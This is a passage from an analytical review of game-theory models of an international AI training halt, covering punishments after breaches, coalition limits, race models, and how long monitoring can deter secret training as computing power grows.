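The threat to resume training is credible only if the injured state would rather race than stay paused after a breach. In the example it would, because its payoff from racing (R) is higher than its payoff from staying paused (S). But if a second racer adds a lot of danger, R could fall below S.

In Gan's model, a state gains from resuming training only if the strategic control it would win back, weighted by the chance of survival, exceeds the extra development cost plus the extra risk to everything else it values. In Gan's illustration, the chance of catastrophe is 20% if one state advances and 40% if both do, and resuming brings a benefit of 1.2 against a combined cost and risk of 0.8. If the state valued survival, apart from strategic control, at more than three times Gan's figure, the cost and risk would exceed the benefit, and its threat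 to resume would not be credible. A government that is very afraid of AI may therefore be the least able to deter others by threatening to race.

Even if a state does better by racing than by standing still while its rival races, racing forever leaves both worse off than a halt. Suppose a state cheats, gets caught and offers to return to the halt. Under Grim, the strategy of racing forever after any breach, each state would get 1 in every future period. If the other state forgave the breach, each would get 3. Both would therefore prefer to return to the halt, and a state that expects forgiveness has no reason not to cheat.

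Farrell and Maskin (1989) raised this objection to the standard theory in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*. They argue that if the parties can talk before they start, they can also talk after a violation. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if no stage of the plan is worse for all the players than some other stage. Grim fails this test because both sides do worse in the punishment stage than in the cooperative one.

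They instead propose a punishment that benefits the victim. The violator cooperates while the victim defects, for just long enough to wipe out the violator's gain, and then both return to cooperation. If the violator refuses, the punishment starts again. In the example, one period of punishment is enough.

| | Period of the breach | Next period | Every later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violator | 5 | 0 | 3 |
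| Victim | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Each state if nobody had cheated | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The violator gains 2 and loses 3 one period later, so cheating brings no net gain if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3. The violator must also prefer to accept its punishment. Refusing would give it 1 instead of 0 now but delay its return to 3 by a period, so it accepts if δ ≥ 1/3. The victim gets 5 during the punishment and would get only 3 by forgiving, so it has no reason to renegotiate.

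If the breach lasts L periods before anyone responds, the victim could have the right to advance for L periods in return. Cheating then brings no net gain if δ<sup>L</sup> ≥ 2/3.

| Periods before the response | δ needed with permanent racing | δ needed with a catch-up of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The credible punishment is milder, so players must be more patient for it to work. However, Farrell and Maskin find that in a prisoner's dilemma between two sufficiently patient players, every outcome the folk theorem allows can survive renegotiation.

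After a breach of an AI treaty, the violator would stop training and accept close inspection while the victim trained past the agreed limit. The treaty could end this phase after a fixed time or once the victim had restored the earlier balance. A victim with a weaker programme might need more time than the breach took, or the use of some of the violator's chips.

This punishment is risky because it consists of the activity the treaty is meant to stop. In the model, the halt after a punishment is worth 3 to each state, as before. In reality, the violator's progress would be hard to undo, because even if it deleted the new system, its researchers would remember how they had built it. The victim would then add progress of its own, probably in a hurry, and the halt would resume at a higher level of capability. Several breaches could raise that level a long way, and if the danger begins at some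 unknown level, a lawful catch-up could reach it. Limiting the victim to the violator's new level would reduce this risk, but a leader would then lose its lead if its follower cheated.

The punishment can also fail if one government fears AI more than the other. The victim wants to use its right to catch up only if its payoff from training alone (T) is higher than its payoff from a mutual halt (C). If it fears AI enough to reverse that order, it would rather return to the halt as soon as the violator stops. A less fearful rival could exploit this by training briefly, stopping when caught, and doing the same again later. The more fearful state would need a different penalty, such as sanctions, that doesn't require it to train.

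### How many states such punishments can hold together

With three or more states, those that punish a cheater by racing also harm each other. Suppose again that pausing costs a state 5 and that each state that pauses gives 3 to every state, including itself. If three states pause, each gets 9 − 5 = 4. Now suppose one of them is caught cheating and has to pause alone as punishment while the other two race. The two racing states get 3 each, but they would get 4 each if they forgave the cheater and all three paused again, so the threat to punish isn't credible.

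With two states, the halt is worth 6 − 5 = 1 to each, and a state that races while the violator pauses gets 3. Each state therefore prefers punishing a violator to resuming the halt, so the pact holds. If the benefit per pauser is 2 instead of 3, a pact of three can also hold, because the halt is worth 1 to each state and punishing is worth 2. A pact of four cannot, because the halt would be worth 3 to each, more than punishing.

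Barrett's 1998 paper shows that in this version of the game, the number of states cannot exceed one plus the ratio of the cost of pausing to the benefit per pauser. The paper uses a punishment called Getting-Even, under which a country cooperates unless it has defected less often than some other country. If one country defects for twenty periods, the others may also defect for twenty. Tit for tat, the better-known rule of copying the other side's last move, would punish that country for only one period.

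Barrett also considers cases in which cooperators benefit more than defectors from others' cooperation. In one example, cooperation costs 10, and each cooperator gives 3 to other cooperators and 2 to defectors. Six or seven countries would all gain from cooperating, but at most four can sustain it.

A gentler punishment doesn't help. In the example of three states with a benefit of 3, if only one of the two victims races while the other keeps pausing, the racer gets 6 and the other gets 1, a total of 7. They would get 8 between them by forgiving the violator, so no payment from the racer to its partner could make both prefer the punishment. Barrett proves this in general for the model.

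Two states always pass the test, because T is above C by definition in a prisoner's dilemma, but three may already be too many. As in the coalition models, larger groups can sustain full cooperation only when there is little to gain from it, in this case because the victims of a violation are eager to restore a valuable halt. The repeated game in Barrett's 1994 paper gives a similar result. The precise limits deserve only moderate trust, since a laboratory experiment, *The Theory of Full International Cooperation* (2004), found very limited support for the two predictions it tested.

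For AI, repeated-game theory gives the strongest support to a pact between the United States and China. If a third state later became able to train frontier systems and joined on equal terms, the threat to resume training that had kept the two in compliance might stop being credible, even if the newcomer fully intended to comply. The parties could perhaps avoid this by reserving the right to catch up for the two largest programmes and deterring the third in some other way.

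### Whether a race with an end can support a halt

Suppose both governments know that the game will last exactly ten periods. In the tenth, neither can be punished later, so both race. Since both will race in the tenth anyway, threatening to do so deters neither from racing in the ninth. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the only equilibrium is for both to race in every period. Fudenberg and Maskin call this the classic example of how a fixed end can destroy cooperation.

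Sceptics of a halt can make this objection without naming a date. An AI race might end when somebody builds a system whose advantage compounds until nobody can catch up. Nuclear deterrence is different, because a state that uses its weapons reveals itself at once and can expect retaliation. A state could pass the decisive point in AI secretly and gain by doing so. Each government knows that the other sees this, so each has a reason to move first. On this view, a halt would unravel however dangerous both sides believed AI to be.

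The objection combines two arguments. The first is that a state could win before its rival responds. If it can, the halt fails even in a game with no end, as the breakout example showed, and only a longer response window can help. The second argument, that cooperation unravels backwards from the last period, is much weaker.

A halt unravels only if both sides can foresee a last period. If the contest instead ends after each period with probability p, it will certainly end some day, but there is no known last period to reason back from. The risk lowers the discount factor from δ to (1 − p)δ, as Ivaldi and colleagues show for a market in which an outsider's invention may wipe out both firms. With a yearly δ of 0.95 and a 30% yearly chance that the contest ends, the effective factor is about 0.67. The example halt then survives a delay of up to about twenty months, compared with more than thirteen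 years without that risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses an uncertain end, with a 20% chance of stopping after the fifth round and after each later one.

This reply is limited because the formula assumes that cheating doesn't affect the chance of a breakthrough. Secret training would raise that chance and make the cheater the likely winner. Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that antitrust authorities can worry less about collusion in markets driven by innovation. For the same reason, AI is an unpromising industry for a halt.

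*A temporary halt with an agreed exit.* A halt with a fixed term has a known end, but whether it unravels depends on what comes next. Suppose that when it expires, the states can either resume training in an agreed order with shared safety tests or scramble to get ahead. If this exit is a trust dilemma, a breach late in the halt could lead them to scramble instead of following the orderly plan. With the example payoffs, a state gains 2 by cheating in the last period, so the threat of a scramble deters this if the orderly exit is worth at least 2 more than the scramble after discounting.

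Fudenberg and Maskin note that results like the folk theorem can hold for finite games if the one-shot game has several equilibria. Benoît and Krishna (1998) cover finite and infinite repetition in a single model, in which cooperation depends on whether players can be threatened with a severe enough punishment in the final phase. If the end of the halt were itself a prisoner's dilemma, governments would race to resume training regardless of how anyone had behaved, and the halt would unravel backward from its last day. Governments considering a five-year halt would therefore need to agree on what happens in the sixth year before they sign.

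States could also deposit money or chips that they would get back only if they kept to the halt. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) proposes a scheme of this kind, in which players build up deposits that are returned only if they cooperate. The scheme restores full cooperation in a game with a known end, provided the game is long enough. One example has eight players and ten rounds. The final refund has to be larger if some players keep cooperating after a violation, because the violator goes on free riding on them. In a halt, someone would have to hold the deposits and be able to refuse to return them to the United States or China.

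Unravelling also requires each government to be sure that the other is purely calculating. Fudenberg and Maskin describe work by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showing that a little doubt on this point can allow cooperation in a finite game. Suppose a government with ten periods left must choose whether to race now or pause until the final period. Ignore discounting, and let x be the chance that the rival will honestly pause until the government cheats. Otherwise, assume the worst case, in which the rival races from the start.

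- Against an honest rival, pausing for nine periods and racing in the tenth gives 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. Racing from the start gives 5 + 9 × 1 = 14.
- Against a racer, pausing once and then racing gives 0 + 9 × 1 = 9. Racing from the start gives 10.

Pausing gains 18 in one case and loses 1 in the other, so it has the higher expected payoff if x is above 1/19, or about 5%. Fudenberg and Maskin add that anecdotes and experiments suggest that people often cooperate in long games with a known end. But the 5% threshold depends on a single betrayal doing little harm to the side betrayed. If S, that side's payoff, were −20 instead of 0, x would have to exceed 54%, and S might be far below −20 if one undetected period could decide the contest.

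If both governments have a C above their T, they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither gains by racing while the other pauses. This holds even on the final day, so the last period does not unravel the pause, though they still need to trust each other. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader with a larger lead prefers a joint pause at a lower cost of catastrophe, because it will probably win anyway and gains little from extra speed.

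The claim that a halt must fail, no matter how dangerous AI is, therefore goes too far. It assumes that the winner gets a prize worth having, but a state that loses control of its system may get nothing. This objection holds only if both governments take the danger seriously enough. If one does not, the other has to plan for a rival that expects to gain by cheating.

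## Models of the AI race: when pausing serves a state's own interest

A halt is much easier to keep if both governments would rather pause together than win the race. Several authors have modelled the AI race to find out how much governments would have to fear the technology to prefer a joint pause. The answer depends on how far one state is ahead of the other, how much winning is worth, and what each side knows.

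### Why racers take risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that most later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

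Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ is the ceiling on capability. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, where s is the teams' safety level and e is the enmity between them. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n with n teams. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and μ = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25%.

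Knowledge changes this figure. Here are the chances of disaster from their formulas with the ceiling still at 1.5:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

In these cases, more teams, more hostility and, more surprisingly, more information about the teams' capabilities make the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

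Knowing how capable a rival is can be dangerous while a race continues, but this is probably only a weak argument against inspecting a halt. Inspectors mainly need to learn whether a rival is training at all, and a treaty could let them do so while hiding much about the rival's capabilities. Changing what racers know can also help. A 2024 paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studies how the information available to rivals can promote cooperation in technology races, according to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon from the American research institute RAND.

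In the 2013 model, the teams cannot agree to stop, and a disaster is never worse for them than a hated rival's victory. The second assumption makes racing look more attractive than it would to a government that feared extinction.

### How bad a catastrophe has to look

Roussel and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both, and if a state that paused wins, there is none. The outcome depends on four quantities:

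- The winner's advantage, w, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, K, is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. (Roussel and colleagues write C, which here already stands for the payoff when both pause.)
- The gap between leader and follower is on a scale on which racing adds 0.15 to a state's strength. A follower 0.15 behind therefore draws level if it races while the leader pauses.
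- The uncertainty, σ, is described in the paper as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In the formulas somebody always wins, so σ really measures how much luck affects who does.

Now let d be the 15% risk, and let p be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. The paper's appendix gives two thresholds, which simplify to:

- If the rival pauses, a state does best to pause when K ≥ (w/d)(1 − e<sup>−d/σ</sup>)p − 1.
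- If the rival races, a state still does best to pause when K ≥ (w(1 − d)/d)(e<sup>d/σ</sup> − 1)p − 1.

With w = 1 and σ = 0.1, the right-hand sides are about 5.18p − 1 and 19.73p − 1.

If two equal states both set K at 4, they consider a catastrophe four times as bad as victory is good. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely, so C is 0.5. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to 82%. But its win would carry a 15% chance of catastrophe and be worth only 0.85 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25 on average, so T is about 0.20. The table repeats the calculation for a lower and a higher K.

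| K | T | C | R | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.18 | −0.31 | Trust dilemma |
| 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Pausing is best whatever the rival does |

At K = 4, a state should pause if it thinks its rival will do so with a probability above 31%.

A gap between the states creates a fourth possibility, in which the leader pauses and the follower races. These are the values of K that produce each result:

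| Gap | Leader's chance if both choose alike | Both race | Only the leader pauses | Trust dilemma | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | Below 2.8 | Never | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |

When the gap is 0.2 and K is 3, the leader pauses even if the follower races. Racing would raise the leader's chance of winning from 62% to 88%, but its victory would then carry the 15% danger. The follower sees this and races, because racing raises its own chance from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this region Subversion.

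By their formulas, racing is hardest to escape at a gap of about 0.13, although they also say that it dominates when the states are nearly equal. At that gap, both states race until K reaches 3.1, while two equal states need a K of only 1.6 to have a stable joint pause available. The obstacle at a moderate gap is the follower, which has less to lose and can still catch up by cutting corners.

A pause is more attractive when luck matters more in the race or the prize is smaller. For equal states, doubling the luck parameter σ lowers the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2, while reducing the prize w to 0.7 instead lowers them to 0.8 and 5.9.

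### Where the 15% comes from, and whose fear counts

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In one with more than 2,700 respondents, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes, while typical median forecasts for extinction are about 5%. Respondents to an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. So 15% is a judgement from the middle of this range. The surveys also didn't measure how much danger racing adds compared with pausing, which is what the model depends on.

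In the model, the risk figure also sets how much speed a state gains by racing, which hides how much the result depends on that figure. If the risk is 5% and the gain in speed shrinks with it, two equal states need a K of 2.9 for a joint pause to be stable, compared with 1.6 at 15%. If the risk is 5% but racing still adds 0.15 to a state's strength, they need a K of 6.8. A government that thinks it can go much faster with a little extra danger will therefore be far harder to persuade to pause.

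The model assumes K is the same for both governments, but each will act on its own estimate. If one of two equal states puts K at 1 and the other puts it at 4, the first races whatever its rival does. The second would prefer a joint pause, but since it can't have one, it races too. If the second state's estimate were 10, it would pause alone and leave its rival with an 82% chance of winning. The less frightened government therefore determines whether there is a joint pause, and frightening the other government more only helps its rival.

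Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising. They cite a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks. This is decent evidence about public opinion and diplomatic language, mostly in the West, but weak evidence about the perceived cost, K, for the people who would decide in Washington or Beijing. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI about the paper, they accept that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect racing to be worth it.

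### What each state keeps if both stop

A more basic problem with applying this model to a halt is that when both states "pause", one of them still builds superintelligence, only safely. The leader in the last row of the gap table is willing to pause because it still expects to win 88% of the time. A real halt would remove that chance of winning.

Suppose that a halt preserves the present balance, worth 0.5 to each state, and that a state that races during the halt is sure to win. With w = 1, T is then 0.85 − 0.15K, which falls below 0.5 when K exceeds about 2.3. Above that value, the game is a trust dilemma whatever the gap. No state ever does best by stopping alone, since its rival would create the same danger on its own. A real halt therefore always needs some trust, and the leader needs a reason to join that the original model doesn't require.

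*The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a payoff of this kind, in which nothing happens if nobody builds. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma once the chance of doom exceeds 1/(1 + k), where doom is k times as bad as victory is good. This threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as victory is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. If the chance of doom is 15%, the game is a trust dilemma when doom is more than about 5.7 times as bad.

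How much a state fears losing doesn't affect this chance, because that fear is again a reason only against pausing alone. The weak part of the essay is its guess that a ratio of nine is conservative. As one reader replied, a leader who hopes superintelligence will let them live almost forever might value winning very highly.

Abraham and colleagues also count the money that states earn on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace people at most mental work. In their model, as in Roussel and colleagues', exactly one country develops AGI. Each country chooses normal or accelerated development, and both bear a cost if either accelerates. Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%. Accelerating then gains a country 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2 on average, before the shared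 cost. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that cost is below 2 and a trust dilemma if it is above.

Suppose that accelerating also earns 0.5 more in each round before AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, there are nine such rounds on average, so the shared cost has to exceed 2 + 4.5 = 6.5. If the chance is 50%, it has to exceed only 2.5. Abraham and colleagues mostly discuss the opposite case, in which cautious development earns more in the meantime, which would help a pause. But companies currently make money by selling each better model, so the unfavourable case seems more realistic. If so, governments may find a halt least attractive while AGI looks distant, and more attractive when there is little time left to arrange one.

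In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds existential risks that build up during the race and suggests that they could create conditions for cooperation.

### Whether victory would last

Katzke and Futerman also conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, but their argument doesn't depend on any particular estimate of the chance of losing control. It starts from the belief, common among people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage.

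Such an advantage would have to include the power to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore have good reason to attack the project before it finished, perhaps limiting itself to cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories to keep the war small. A state could escape this danger only if it could hide the project, or if its rivals did not understand what was at stake or thought they could still win. In the terms used earlier, the threat of attack lowers T as well as R, so even a government confident of controlling its AI might prefer a joint halt.

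They add that only an extremely fast rise in capability could produce a decisive advantage, and that control is hardest during fast rises. A superintelligence strong enough to dominate other countries would also give whoever controlled it enormous power at home. That is a serious objection for a democracy, although a ruler who expected to hold that power might not mind.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, share the conclusion but are less sure that a race would lead to war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a programme, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over work that looks harmless. They think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. If so, fear of war would do little to deter a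 state from starting a race and might only deter it near the end.

They also report doubts about whether a winner could keep its lead. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. Two of the three, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already argued in 2025 that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a less durable lead means a lower w. If w is below about 0.39, two equal states would prefer a joint pause even at K = 0, where a catastrophe is no worse than total defeat, because racing spoils 15% of victories and winning isn't worth much more than coming second.

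Two arguments for restraint start from opposite premises: that the advantage is decisive, so racing invites attack, or that it is short-lived, so racing gains little. A government would be most tempted to race if it expected a lead large enough to be worth having but not alarming enough to provoke a war.

### The claim that China is not racing

Rendall and colleagues doubt that there is a two-sided race to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that mostly American-linked actors have constructed and promoted the story of such a race. They note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which would be odd if it believed it was in a race for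 world dominance.

The public record can't rule out a secret programme, and some of it suggests Chinese interest in superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. That is a company's plan, though, and Abraham and colleagues see evidence that China may be concentrating on spreading AI through its economy while the United States concentrates on the most advanced models.

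Whether China is racing matters most in a trust dilemma, where, as Rendall and colleagues worry, a false belief that it is could be enough to start a race that neither state wanted. But even if China is not racing now, that does not mean it would agree to a halt. If it plans to adopt models cheaply soon after others develop them, a halt at the frontier would eventually leave it without better models to adopt.

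### Companies and governments inside the race

These two-state models all treat a government as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the United States holds a presidential election every four years, and that what helps a party win the next one may harm the country later. A state's payoffs from a halt could therefore change suddenly, even if the technology stayed the same.

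*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms whose profits rise with their own technology and fall with their rivals', while the danger to everyone grows as the frontier advances. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop, which is again a trust dilemma. But if firms cannot see clearly whether the others have stopped, the result is a war of attrition, in which each firm carries on despite the danger and hopes the others will stop first. Firms that all want to stop can therefore carry on for some time. If governments had the same difficulty seeing into each other's data centres, agreeing that the game is a trust dilemma would not be enough to end the race.

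*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) simulates researchers deciding whether to follow ethical norms. They copy others who do well, and a group risks a loss if too few of its members cooperate. Cooperation does best in small groups where it requires little sacrifice and members see a high risk in failure. A halt between two governments would involve a small group and perhaps a high perceived risk, but it would require a large sacrifice, so the model only partly supports the claim that pausing serves a state's own interest.

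### How much a cheater gains

Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a test of whether an agreement between two governments will hold. The test appears in *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are devices built into AI chips that could prove what the chips have done or block forbidden uses. The test applies to any agreement, including those that don't use these devices.

Suppose the agreement is worth 1 to each state, winning the race is worth U, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0. If one state breaks the agreement, the other notices and races too. The race ends in catastrophe with probability z, and if it doesn't, the state that cheated wins with probability v. Neither state gains by cheating as long as U × (1 − z) × v is below 1.

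With U = 1.5 and a risk of catastrophe z of 10%, the agreement holds if a cheater's chance of winning, v, is below 74%. Two equal states that restarted at the same moment would each have a 50% chance, so the head start from cheating would have to add about 24 percentage points to break the agreement. If U is 2, the limit falls to 56%, and a head start worth about 6 points is enough. A higher risk of catastrophe can offset this. With U = 2 and z = 33%, the limit is 75%.

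Aarne and Petrie also say that cooperation is stable whatever the head start if z exceeds 1/U, but their own inequality gives a cutoff of 1 − 1/U. The two cutoffs agree at U = 2. If winning is worth 4, the correct cutoff is 75% and theirs is 25%, so theirs is far too low for states that badly want to win.

They admit that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe is unrealistic, because a state would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the limit in the first example drops from 74% to 61%.

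Since U and z depend mostly on what governments believe, a treaty's drafters have most control over v, the cheater's chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie ask which kind of agreement raises v least, and they conclude that a less strict one may give the cheater a smaller head start. Suppose chips block forbidden training. If one state secretly finds a way around the block, its rival's chips stay locked until the rival works out how to unlock them. If chips only report what they have run, cheating is easier, but a state that detects it can respond at once with all its computing power.

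The same readiness to respond would make a collapse more dangerous, because both states could immediately use large stocks of unrestricted chips for banned work. Aarne and Petrie think blocking would be more stable only if a state could gain a decisive advantage before others could react. With nearly continuous monitoring, a state would have to gain that advantage within perhaps hours, which they did not find plausible in 2025. An agreement that relied on occasional inspections would give a cheater much longer.

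## A model of a halt while computing power grows: how long it can last

Most of the race models leave out the computing power that builds up during a halt and shortens the response window. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, includes this growth in the fullest model so far of a self-enforcing AI halt and calculates how long two states could sustain one.

The inputs are illustrative, so the model's dates are not forecasts. Most of the inputs about AI come from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group gave several of its figures "for the sake of example". Gan acknowledges choosing the governments' payoffs without any evidence. The model is more useful for working out which quantities determine how long a halt lasts, and how much each matters.

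### How a follower catches up

The model has two states, a leader and a follower six months behind it. At the start, the leader has just built an AI that can do all of a company's software engineering. At full speed, it would need another 18 months to build one that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. Each state's computing power doubles every six months. Research has diminishing returns, so four times the computing power only doubles research speed. The growth in computing power alone therefore doubles research speed every year, and better AI models increase it further.

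The follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion is fast while the gap is wide, because there is a lot to copy, and slows as the gap closes.

Suppose the leader halts when the gap is 6 units and the follower is gaining 1 unit a month, 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. At that pace the follower would draw level in six months. But once it has closed half the gap, diffusion adds only 0.4 units a month, and near the end the follower gains little more than the 0.2 from its own research. It draws level after about 12 months, twice the original six-month lead.

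Let u be the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. If both states were moving at the same steady speed until then, catching up takes (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u times as long as the original lead. In the example, u is 4, so catching up takes about twice as long as the lead.

Gan uses this formula in reverse to estimate how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. These figures imply that diffusion accounts for about 80% of the follower's progress if the lead is six months, 94% if it is four months, and 58% if it is eight. Nobody has measured this share directly, and much of the later analysis depends on it.

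A leader could therefore halt alone for up to 12 months without losing its lead. In the simulations, a 12-month halt by the leader alone lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A joint halt of the same length lowers it only slightly more, to 27%, but a joint halt can last longer. The chance falls to 7% with a joint halt of 24 months and to 2.3% with one of 36 months.

These low figures depend on the assumption that the first state to finish also ends the danger from the other's programme, perhaps by using its AI defensively. If both programmes run to completion instead, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month joint halt is 79%.

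Slowing down alone can backfire. If the follower keeps racing, a domestic cap on monthly risk raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader mostly in the late, dangerous stages, so the follower, whose safety research is weaker, catches up just when the danger is greatest.

### One round of the game

The next part of the model determines whether two governments would agree to a halt and keep it. In each government's payoff, surviving is worth 1 and strategic control is worth 4 in total. The model subtracts 0.8 from the payoff for developing AI or 0.2 for pausing. The two governments share control equally if they both pause or both race. If only one races and the other doesn't respond, the racer gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do.

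| Outcome for a state | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival doesn't respond (T) | 80% | 1 + 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause (C) | 90% | 1 + 2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race (R) | 60% | 1 + 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival races (S) | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both states race and get 1.0 each. At each review date the governments go through these steps:

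1. The leader proposes an amount of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race.
2. If the follower accepts, both states pay for the monitoring in advance.
3. Each state either pauses or secretly resumes training.
4. If one state cheats, the monitors may find proof before the response window closes. The other state then decides whether to restart its own training, which would bring both payoffs to 1.0. If the proof comes too late, the cheater gets 3.2 and its victim 0.6.

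The victim restarts because 1.0 is better than 0.6, although this changes when racing becomes more dangerous.

### What deterrence needs and what the states will pay

Let x be the chance that the monitors find a secret programme in time. Cheating is worth 3.2 with probability 1 − x and 1.0 with probability x, or 3.2 − 2.2x on average. Pausing is worth 2.5, so cheating is no better than pausing when x is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. The same fraction, (T − C)/(T − R), set the required patience in the repeated game.

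A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating because a cheater's payoff falls by 1.5 if it is caught and rises by only 0.7 if it isn't. But a state that did cheat under this minimum amount of monitoring would succeed 68% of the time, so the halt depends on neither government trying.

The model measures monitoring by m, the monthly rate at which monitors would find an existing secret programme. If this rate is steady, their chance of finding the programme within w months is 1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>, which is at least 32% when m × w is at least 0.383. With a window of 12 months, m has to be at least 0.032, so the monitors could take 31 months on average to find a secret programme and still deter it.

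There is also a limit to what the governments will pay. Monitoring costs each of them 27m, and a halt is worth 1.5 more than a race before this cost. Neither will therefore accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. A halt can hold if the minimum for deterrence is below this maximum:

- Deterrence requires m ≥ 0.383/w.
- Participation requires m ≤ 0.056.

The two limits meet when w is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the states have less time than this to respond to a breakout, enough monitoring to deter one would cost more than the halt is worth to them.

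The governments could not buy much more safety even at the start. The most monitoring they would accept gives a 49% chance of finding a breakout within 12 months. To keep a breakout's chance of success below 10%, they would have to pay 5.2 each, more than twice what the halt is worth. A cautious defence ministry would probably find a 49% chance of detection alarming, and might refuse to sign an agreement that is stable in the model.

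The result is also sensitive to the prize. If T were above 3.9 and the other payoffs were unchanged, no halt would be possible even on the first day. Doubling the value of strategic control from 4 to 8, which changes T, C and R together, lengthens the critical window to about 8.9 months. Gan has no evidence for either number.

### Why the window closes

While both states keep the halt, the capability gap between them doesn't change, but a secret programme that begins later does its own research faster and takes less time to catch up.

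| Month of the halt | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Longest average wait for a finding that still deters | Cost of monitoring to each state | Value of the halt after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

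Each state can get a value of 1.0 by racing, so the states will keep the halt only if it is worth at least that much. Its value falls below 1.0 after month 18.9, when catching up takes less than 6.89 months. At month 24, the states could still deter cheating, but both would prefer to race. A treaty that gave inspectors a fixed deadline for finding a secret programme would also fail over time. A ten-month deadline would be short enough at the start of the halt but too long a year later.

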